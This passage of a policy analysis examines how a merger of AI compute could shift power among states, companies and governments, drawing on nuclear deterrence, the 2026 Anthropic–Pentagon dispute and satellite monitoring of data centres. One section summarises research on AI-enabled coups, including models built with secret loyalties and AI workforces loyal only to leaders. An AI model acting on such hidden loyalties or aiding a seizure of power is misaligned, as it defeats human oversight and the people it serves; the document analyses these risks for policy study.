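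Three further differences affect stability more directly. The first is that compute is general-purpose, whereas the enrichment level of uranium reveals a good deal about its intended use. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to below 5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. An inspector who found a large stock at 90% would have good reason for alarm, but would learn almost nothing about the owner's plans from finding a million new chips.

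Chips also lose their relative value quickly. Uranium enriched in the 1960s would still work in a bomb today. But if the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a stock that is 10% of the total now will be 0.6% in three years unless its owner adds to it. A lagging state that expects to keep buying chips can therefore wait, because a merger gives its rival no permanent stockpile. The leader, however, has a reason to use its advantage early.

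Most compute belongs to private companies, while governments own or closely supervise almost all production of weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium to 90% is a political decision, and a state's rivals can treat it as one, but a merger between companies is not clear evidence that a government has decided anything.

Sastry and colleagues note that nuclear controls developed over decades and in response to crises, which left a patchwork of rules. They are still encouraged by the low number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. This is fair evidence that governments can control a dangerous technology, but they took much longer to do so than the months a compute merger might take.

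### Whether a lead in compute could defeat nuclear deterrence

The comparison would matter much less if AI could make nuclear retaliation impossible, because the leader in AI would then have the decisive advantage that advocates of racing expect. Fearon thinks AI could do this only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against whatever survived. He considers both unlikely.

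A disarming strike depends on finding submarines and mobile launchers and tracking them until weapons arrive. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) accept that machine learning could help by searching large amounts of sensor data, and that unmanned vessels could track submarines. They also note that the strike needs this information in real time, which limits what better analysis can achieve.

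Destroying all of a state's nuclear weapons in one attack is very hard because there are so many targets. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Even if the enemy had a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one survived, and one might be enough to destroy a city. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions, so even an excellent AI system could not give its government a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

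The defender can also respond by building decoys, choosing locations at random, or keeping missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy vessels cannot follow them. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining so much incomplete sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Fearon's argument does not need a claim that strong, because deterrence survives if the attacker remains unsure.

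Cyber operations are the most serious challenge, because the failures they cause need not be independent. One flaw in a communications network might cut off all 100 launchers at once, in which case the calculation above would no longer apply. Fearon replies that the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. He expects states to isolate their nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and to use printed codes that intruders could not read electronically. These precautions seem practical, but a state that discovered its weakness only during a crisis could not take them in time.

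Missile defence is even harder. An attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably, and nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. Fearon suggests that a state facing a near-perfect defence could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory or release underwater drones near the enemy's ports. These methods might preserve deterrence, but they would be extremely dangerous and leave the world less stable than it is now, because hidden weapons are hard to guard and easy to misinterpret.

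A merger alone would do little to bring either a disarming strike or a perfect defence closer, because the sensors and interceptors would still take years to build, giving rivals time to adapt. States with small arsenals have more to fear than the United States or Russia, because fewer things have to go right for an attacker. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025 by public estimates and was adding more, which should make it less sensitive to an American lead in AI over time.

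If secure retaliation survives, it greatly limits what a lead in AI can achieve. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion. He compares conflict between countries without nuclear weapons to wrestling, where strength decides the result, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is far behind in AI can still outbid the leader if it cares more about what is at stake.

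This also weakens the incentive for preventive attack. In the earlier bargaining example, a state that valued being dominated at −10 units attacked at a war cost of 4 if it expected its chance of victory to fall from 0.5 to 0.3. If its nuclear weapons ensure that it can at worst lose the prize, an outcome worth zero, it never attacks at that cost. Secure retaliation makes falling behind less harmful and war more destructive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly question whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely, though they still count preventive war among the major risks of racing.

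Nuclear deterrence has limits, because a threat of nuclear war is much more credible in defence of a capital than over a disputed island or a lost export market. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory of marginal value to a nuclear-armed opponent, and that better targeting could help a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also makes an exception for the extreme case of AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, against which he offers no defence.

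The world could also become more dangerous even if deterrence survived. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states are most likely to accept risky automation when they doubt their ability to retaliate. A government that believed a rival's merger threatened its weapons might let software shorten the time between warning and launch, even if the merged project had found no way to threaten them. This would increase the chance of a false alarm in the way Schelling described.

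### Likenesses and differences

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Compute | Implication for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure retaliation | Hidden forces can strike back after an attack | Surviving chips do not cancel a rival's lead | Protecting data centres on both sides would not remove the fear of falling behind |
| Gain from striking first | Large if the strike disarms the victim | Usually small, because the victim keeps its other weapons | Preventive attack is a greater danger than pre-emptive attack |
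| A sufficient amount | Enough surviving weapons to destroy an enemy's cities | None known | Little reason to stop building |
| Moving what already exists | Soviet missiles in Cuba | Leases, government orders and seizures | A crisis can start suddenly, but leaders may have months before the balance changes |
| Concentration | Many warheads on one missile | Many chips at one site | Each target becomes more tempting |
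| Threshold for breakout | About 25 kg of uranium-235 | Unknown | Rivals may act too early or too late |
| Visible purpose | Enrichment level gives a strong clue | The same chips serve almost any use | Reassurance is harder |
| Durability | Enriched uranium keeps its value for decades | Relative value falls within a few years | Rivals can wait, but the leader may hurry |
| Copying | Designs are of little use without fissile material | A stolen model can run on far fewer chips than trained it | Theft can replace attack, and leads are shorter |
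| Ownership | Governments control the weapons | Companies own most chips | Commercial deals may look like national strategy |

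## Balances among companies and between companies and the state

A compute merger can upset the balance among companies, or between a company and its own government, even though companies have no armies. This balance is the distribution of chips, money, expertise and legal authority that determines how much pressure each actor can put on the others. A merger could lead the remaining developers to race faster and cut their safety work. It could remove the independent developers who can check what the largest project does. It could also give a government and a company reason to coerce each other before either becomes too dependent on the other. These effects are possible even if the country's total compute, which a foreign rival would watch, stays the same.

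### Gradual concentration and sudden mergers

Compute may become much more concentrated without any merger. The projection that Epoch AI made in May 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20% of the world's AI compute to about 80% within five years, assumes that their compute grows a third faster than the total. After *t* years they would have

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

After 5.6 years the formula gives more than 100%, so their growth would have to slow before then.

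Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. If the two companies began with 15% of the world's compute and grew only a fifth faster than the world, they would have 37% after five years. Long-term contracts commit much of the remaining compute to other customers. Once the two companies had most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs only if the whole industry did the same, which Epoch AI thinks would require AI investment to more than double every year.

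Concentration might also stop before only one developer is left. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

A merger would give competitors much less time to adjust. If OpenAI and Anthropic had merged in December 2025, the new company would immediately have directed 2.9 million H100e, more than any other developer. Under Epoch AI's projection, by contrast, competitors would have years to raise money, sign contracts or complain to regulators.

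However, merger law is better suited to stopping a sudden deal than gradual growth. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. For the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, this index, calculated from their shares of compute, was about 2,200, and a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have raised it to 3,300. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, regulators presume harm if a deal raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. Regulators would normally look at sales rather than chips and count more companies, but a deal this large would certainly attract their attention. If the two companies grew separately, or leased rivals' sites as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, regulators might have no merger to review.

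It is unclear whether either kind of concentration would make developers race harder. A company that suddenly fell behind might shorten its safety tests or look for a merger partner of its own. Or it might give up and rent out its chips, leaving fewer companies in the race. Competition also has some safety benefits. Forethought notes that rival developers scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can recognise them.

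### One project in place of several

A merger of all the leading American laboratories would end competition among them. In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson argue that this would concentrate power within the United States. The merged project would have more resources than any of the laboratories it replaced, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses. People outside it would have less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best systems quickly and cheaply.

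The project would also become closer to the executive, because a president can give more attention to one project than to each of five. It could then draw on the state's other resources, and the project and the executive would be less able to restrain each other.

The argument about access is the weakest of these for now. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026, so the public would still have capable AI unless the government restricted open-weight models too. The loss of outside expertise seems more serious. Journalists and judges can investigate a laboratory, but few could tell whether its developers had tampered with a model.

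*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Coups have so far required many people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, the attempt to remove the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle.

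Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup. Three features of such AI would help them:

- An AI workforce could be loyal to the institution's leaders alone, with no staff who might refuse an order.
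- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that its other users would struggle to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses how such a group might take power. The group could subvert the existing armed forces or, if private, build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. This last route may need the least new equipment, because the leader already commands the armed forces and the civil service. A merger ordered by a president therefore seems more worrying in this respect than one between two companies.

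Davidson and colleagues treat concentration between projects and concentration within the leading project as separate risk factors. A merger increases the first, since it leaves no outside developer with comparable AI to detect or resist a coup, but it does not necessarily increase the second. A merged project whose best model was open to thousands of staff and outside auditors might be safer than a small company where only the chief executive and a few colleagues could use it. The argument also assumes that AI becomes far more capable and that armed forces hand over important functions to it, and a merger alone would cause neither.

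Hadshar and Davidson consider several replies in favour of a single project. It would not have to race against other Western laboratories, although its own teams might still compete. It might also have better security, making it harder for criminals or terrorists to steal a dangerous model.

A government could also design checks into a single project. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or confine the project to training and safety testing. It could require the project to publish its risk analyses and forbid it from lobbying or investing in media companies.

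Such rules could prevent much abuse while they lasted. But a single project would share its technology only because of a policy, which its government could reverse, whereas competing companies share theirs because they would otherwise lose customers. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though they stress that they are very uncertain. They also expect how well a project is designed to matter more than how many projects there are.

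### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of War and Anthropic fought over who decides how the military may use an AI model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

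On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

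Hegseth also wanted defence contractors and the firms that work with them to end all business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic rents almost all its compute, much of it from Amazon and Google, which are also defence contractors. Taken literally, the order could have cut Anthropic off from the chips that run its models.

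The government's strongest leverage was its ability to buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a forum post on the case, reports that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but argues that the department could not replace such a deeply embedded supplier in three days. Hegseth allowed six months for the handover. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays CNBC reporting that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

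Anthropic's leverage came from this dependence, its other customers and investors, and the courts. The company claims that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that relied on defence contracts might have had to give in.

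Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each separately, winning one case and losing the other. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one law and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that a supplier can do so without a bad motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.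 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The government's best argument is that armed forces cannot rely on a supplier that may withhold its product from a lawful operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, thinks Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, as Lin accepted it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to defence.

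The appeals court's reading could also apply well beyond AI models. National Law Review warns that the government could exclude a software company merely because the company can cut off a customer who does not pay. Any company that rents out computing capacity has the same ability.

A merger would change the leverage that companies and the state have over each other. If the leading developers combined under private management, Hegseth's successor would no longer have many other vendors to choose from. Excluding the merged company would badly hurt the armed forces, so a government that wanted it to comply would have more reason to use compulsion. If the government itself directed the merged project, there might be no independent company left to refuse its demands or challenge them in court.

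### Where the comparison with war holds

The premise that a merger produces a large, fast shift in power (P1) is often more plausible for companies than for states. A merger of two American laboratories leaves the balance of total compute between the United States and China unchanged, but it immediately changes the competition the other American laboratories face. Rival companies would also usually learn of a large merger in time to respond (P2), because boards, regulators and customers would be involved.

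Commitment problems (P3) are much less severe between companies, because courts can enforce their contracts. In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state attacked because war was worth 4 units to it and waiting only 2.8. The rising state could not credibly promise anything beyond the current period. If a court could enforce its promises, the rising state could offer 0.4 units in every period, which is worth 4 units today, the same as war. The rising state would keep the other 6, compared with 4 from fighting.

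Enforcement does not even have to be reliable. Suppose the rising side hands over the whole of this period's prize and promises all the later ones too. If there is a one-in-six chance that a court will enforce the promise, waiting is worth

1 + 0.9 × (1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 2) = 4 units

Two companies could therefore settle a dispute that two states with the same incentives might fight over. Regulators can help in the same way, for example by approving a merger only if the merged company keeps supplying its competitors with compute.

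Enforcement between a government and a company is less dependable, partly because a government, unlike a company, can sometimes change the law to escape a contract. Courts are also slow compared with the growth of compute. Lin's final judgment came six months after the ban, and a developer whose compute quadruples every year doubles it in that time. Lin (2026) had suspended the measures in March, but that order did not require the department to use Anthropic's products. The Washington court refused to suspend the other designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during a war and saw the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial.

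The premise about force (P4) holds for governments but not for companies. Companies can sue a rival, hire away its staff or even steal its models, but they cannot lawfully use force to stop a merger. A government can send officials into a data centre on its own soil without fearing military retaliation. Because coercion is so easy and carries so little risk, a government that expects to become dependent on one company has a motive to act while it still has other suppliers, much as a declining state may attack while it is still strong. Conflicts of this kind may therefore be more common than wars between states, but they will usually be far less destructive.

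Courts can restrain only those who cannot defy them. A company with its own AI-controlled force could ignore a judgment, and so could a president whose armed forces no longer relied on people who might refuse an unlawful order. Everyone else in the country would then face the same commitment problem as a weak state dealing with a much stronger one.

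## Warning signs and how far they can be trusted

A government can use satellites to watch a rival build new data centres, but not to detect a merger between the owners of existing ones, because the sites look the same afterwards. Epoch AI's public database entry *Google Omaha* is typical of what outsiders can learn about a site. It estimates that the Nebraska site has computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips and 237 MW of power for its computers. It also identifies Google as the owner of the chips, but labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

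Outsiders get a year or more of warning when an actor builds new computing capacity, but they may get none when actors merge the capacity they already have. The signs of a merger are indirect and most have innocent explanations, so a government that acts on them will often be wrong.

### Physical signs

Large AI data centres are recognisable because they produce so much heat that most need cooling equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts look for this equipment together with backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. They then use the type, number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can draw:

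IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

In theory, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, but where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site estimated at 1 GW would probably have between 0.7 and 1.4 GW. These results may be slightly too favourable, because Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit some of the same reference data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled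 condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model gave an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

Some of these errors cancel out in a national total. If the errors were independent, an estimate of the total for 13 sites of equal size would have about an 80% chance of being within 10% of the truth. But a wrong assumption about which chips a company installs would affect all of its sites.

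Coverage is a bigger limitation. Epoch AI estimates that its database included 46% of the world's operating AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, though coverage elsewhere is growing. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has just 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Intelligence agencies presumably see more than public researchers do, but they also have to find a site before they can measure it.

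Satellite images can also fail to show growth inside a building. Epoch AI projects that the power capacity of Google's Omaha site will rise 1.7-fold by late 2028 while its compute rises 4.5-fold, mainly because newer chips do more work per watt. An observer who measured only cooling and power would miss most of that increase.

Construction gives the longest warning of any sign. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at between just over one year and about 3.6 years. Satellite images are more reliable than company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the two for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but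 an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was still going up in August. Khazna originally promised to open the site by September 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase.

Permits and grid-power requests can reveal a project before construction starts, but plans change, and some companies build more than their permits allow. At xAI's Colossus 1 data center, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although the company had permission for only 15. Anyone who relied on the permits would have underestimated the site's power supply.

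Heat and electricity use could in principle reveal a change in how a site uses its chips. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal images can show a new site starting up days or weeks before an announcement. SatVu sells such images, so independent tests would be more convincing. At an operating site, customer demand tends to rise and fall during the day, while a long training run keeps the chips busy around the clock. If several companies' sites all switched from daily swings to constant use within a week, the companies might have started working on one project. But each company might instead have started its own training run or filled idle hours with non-urgent work.

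New fibre between competitors' sites would be stronger evidence, since training one model across distant data centres requires very fast links. Its construction might give months of warning. However, cloud companies lay fibre for many reasons, and a merged project could lease existing cables. It would not need new links to serve customers or run small experiments.

### Whether a large site could be hidden

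There seems to be no published test of whether a state could hide a large AI data centre, so the evidence comes from what public researchers find and miss. A very large site would be hard to disguise. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a 1 GW site draws enough electricity for about a million American homes and must release nearly all of that energy as heat.

Smaller sites are easier to miss. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings, and that some of the equipment that would identify them may be indoors. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, a state would need 11 sites of about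 100 MW each to hide one million H100e. It would also have to hide the chip purchases and keep the staff quiet.

Merging known data centres requires none of this concealment. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are generally better for tracking construction than for tracking activity at a finished site. To surprise its rivals, a state would therefore do better to merge capacity they have already counted than to build a secret site.

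### Commercial signs

Chip sales give a few months' notice of new capacity, and sometimes less. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, said it cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025, according to Epoch AI. Like construction, chip sales reveal new capacity but not mergers of existing capacity. An exception would be a government order redirecting chips that others had already bought.

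Rivals can learn that control of computing capacity has changed hands if the companies announce the lease, as SpaceX and Anthropic did for Colossus 1. If the companies don't announce a lease, it might show up later in their accounts. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's spending on compute would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. A rival that waited for quarterly results would learn about such a change only after the new tenant had started using the computers.

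A secret attempt to rent a lot of compute should raise rental prices, but an ordinary boom raises them too. Epoch AI attributes the roughly 30% rise in 2026 largely to the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both companies had announced. A sudden rise would be more suspicious if no known customer were expanding.

Customers would notice within hours if a merged project took over the chips that served them. Their loss of service might be the quickest sign of a merger, but it is easy to misread. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Compute Concentration and Systemic Risk in the Digital Economy*, warns that because companies reveal little about how they allocate compute, foreign governments may mistake routine maintenance, commercial changes or outages for hostile acts. Rakotoarimanga gives no data to support this forecast, but cloud services fail often enough to make such mistakes likely. The length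 of the disruption is a better guide, because most outages end within a day or so, while a project that wanted the chips would keep them.

### Laws, secrecy and research

A government that forced companies to pool their compute would probably need a legal order, which companies in the United States could challenge in court. This could give a rival some weeks of notice, though the government could classify the order. The use of emergency powers is not alarming in itself, since the American government used the Defense Production Act to obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. An order for companies to hand their capacity to a single project would be much more alarming.

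Nationalising data centres can also be defensive. Rakotoarimanga expects governments to invest in domestic computing to depend less on foreign suppliers, and warns that adversaries may see this as preparation for an aggressive break in digital ties or for a shift in the strategic balance.

Secrecy around a building project is a weak warning sign. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center in your town* notes that developers often use vague names such as "technology campus", which can describe many kinds of legitimate development. It recommends looking for large parcels of land near high-voltage lines and plans for new substations. New secrecy at existing laboratories would be more informative, especially if staff suddenly needed security clearances or several companies stopped reporting their capacity at the same time.

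A halt in publication has revealed a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He inferred that the two countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. This inference would be weaker for AI, because developers already keep many results secret for commercial reasons. It would be stronger if several competitors stopped publishing at the same time, since each normally decides for itself what to release.

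Developers use new models internally before releasing them, often for months, so internal use alone is no cause for alarm. A rival should worry more if releases stopped while the laboratories kept acquiring compute and withdrew their staff from outside work. Such evidence would probably come from leaks or espionage, which might be slow, incomplete or deliberately misleading.

### What rivals do

A state that feared a merger might start stealing models, disperse its own computing equipment, or put its forces on alert. Each could warn the merging state of an attack, but only alerts are fairly rare. States spy on AI companies all the time, and they may disperse equipment because of a power shortage or as a precaution. Even alerts can be hard to interpret, because military exercises can look like preparations for war.

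Public threats are a poor guide to attacks on data centres. Help Net Security reports that Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets only about a month after its drones had hit Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, too late to warn of that attack. Iran later threatened the Stargate site in the Emirates but did not carry out the threat.

A change in the type of cyber intrusion might be a more useful warning sign. An intruder who copies models probably wants to catch up, while one who gains access to a data centre's power or cooling controls and takes nothing may be preparing to damage it. Investigators often have to study an intrusion for weeks before they can tell which kind it is.

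### How often a warning would be right

Even a fairly good warning system produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a particular rival carries out a hidden merger. The system detects 80% of hidden mergers, and it also gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, there would be 20 hidden mergers, of which the system would detect 16. The other 980 years would bring 98 false alarms. The chance that a warning is right is therefore

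16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14%

Adding a second signal of the same quality makes warnings considerably more reliable if the two signals are independent, meaning that whatever causes a false alarm in one has no effect on the other. Both signals would appear in about 12.8 of the 20 years with a merger and 9.8 of the 980 years without one, so 57% of the years with both signals would have a merger. The table shows other combinations.

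| Evidence | Chance of a hidden merger |
|---|---|
| One signal checked, no warning | 0.5% |
| Two signals checked, one warning | 3.5% |
| One signal checked, one warning | 14% |
| Two signals checked, two warnings | 57% |
| Three signals checked, three warnings | 91% |

In practice, warning signals often have a common cause. A power failure at a large site could both cut off customers and push up rental prices, and a government that treated these as two separate warnings would count one event twice. If half of one signal's false alarms coincided with false alarms in the other, a warning from both would be right only 21% of the time.

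A government that waited for both signals before acting would miss 36% of hidden mergers instead of 20%, and even more if one signal arrived months after the other.

Preventing false alarms helps more than detecting more mergers. If the system in the example detected every merger, a single warning would still be right only 17% of the time. If it kept its 80% detection rate but gave false alarms in 1% of years instead of 10%, a warning would be right 62% of the time. Analysts should therefore spend much of their effort ruling out innocent explanations, such as outages and ordinary business deals.

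Watching more signals without raising the standard of proof produces more false alarms. If six independent signals each gave a false alarm in 10% of years, at least one false alarm would occur in 47% of years.

The 2% in this example is an assumption, and there is no historical record to estimate it from. If the true figure were 0.2%, a single warning would be right less than 2% of the time, and at 10% it would be right almost half the time. Friedman (2019) observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics tend to be the most subjective, and that no known method reliably predicts when wars will break out. A leader who already believes a rival is planning a merger will therefore find the same warning much more convincing than a sceptic would. Even a correct warning does not show that the merger is dangerous.

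### The missile gap

A well-known false alarm about a rival's strategic power began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, soon afterwards. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

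Forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers varied widely. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, in late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs in 1960, while Air Force intelligence expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36, but the true number was two. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists forecasts the agencies made in 1960 for mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected 50 ICBMs, the CIA 150, and the Air Force 200.

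On 21 September 1961, American intelligence agencies sharply reduced their estimate of the Soviet long-range missile force, to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the assessment. Air Force intelligence dissented and said there were about 50. The United States had deployed at least as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union throughout the period.

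A CIA history (1975) says the dispute was essentially about missing information. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, add biased analysis, Soviet deception and real Soviet successes in testing missiles as causes. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The Air Force's estimates also supported its case for more money.

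Analysts had also estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and the public debate treated these figures as forecasts. The Arms Control Association notes that the Defense Department did not begin to estimate the probable Soviet programme until January 1960. The same mistake would be easy to make with compute. A Chinese analyst who counted all the operating compute in the United States, five to seven times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, would greatly overestimate the largest American project.

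AI companies may also exaggerate their computing capacity to attract investors and customers, much as Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength to impress Americans. If a foreign government believes such a claim, it may start preparing for a threat that does not exist.

Satellites eventually settled the argument about missiles. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, but definitive proof came only in late 1961. The September estimate rested on good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Analysts could also recognise missile sites because they resembled the Soviet test range. Satellite images could not settle a dispute about a merger in the same way, because they don't show who directs the chips, which is the fact in dispute.

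The false alarm did not cause a war, but it was expensive. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. This is plausible given the shock of Sputnik, though the CIA was defending its own record. The growing American lead was probably one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, so the alarm may have helped create a real danger later.

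### How imprecise intelligence leads to mistaken war

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how uncertainty about a rival's weapons programme can lead to a preventive war against a state that has no such programme. The threat of attack deters dangerous investments that rivals can see, but a state that thinks it can hide one may be tempted to shift the balance of power before its rival can react. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

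The earlier bargaining example shows how strong the evidence has to be. War was worth 4 units to the declining state. Peace was worth 2.8 if its chance of victory was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.3. If there has been no merger and its chance stays at 0.5, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.5 − 1) = 4.6 units. If *π* is the probability that the merger is real, the state should attack when

2.8 × *π* + 4.6 × (1 − *π*) < 4

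The state attacks when *π*, the probability that the warning is right, is above one-third. A single warning, which is right 14% of the time, is not enough. Two independent warnings raise the probability to 57%, so the state attacks, and 43% of the wars it starts this way are mistakes.

Now suppose the declining state has an 80% chance of winning if it attacks immediately and a 30% chance after a merger. War is then worth 7 units, and peace is worth 7.3 without a merger and 2.8 with one. The state should attack if it thinks there is more than a 7% chance that the merger is real. A single warning is now enough to justify an attack, and 86% of the attacks that follow one will be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming.

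Deterrence makes this problem worse. If fear of attack halves the chance of a hidden merger from 2% to 1%, the system gives just as many false alarms but has fewer real mergers to detect. A single warning is then right only 7.5% of the time.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. American intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to remain unsure what weapons he had. A government that keeps its compute secret to hide a weakness could likewise appear to be hiding a merger.

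The Iraqi case shows the danger of poor intelligence, but it is less useful as a guide to relations between great powers, because the United States expected to win quickly and Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the example, the declining state should never attack if each side would lose 4 units or more in a war, even if it is certain that the merger is real. Mistaken sabotage is more plausible than mistaken war, because a state may expect to escape blame for sabotage.

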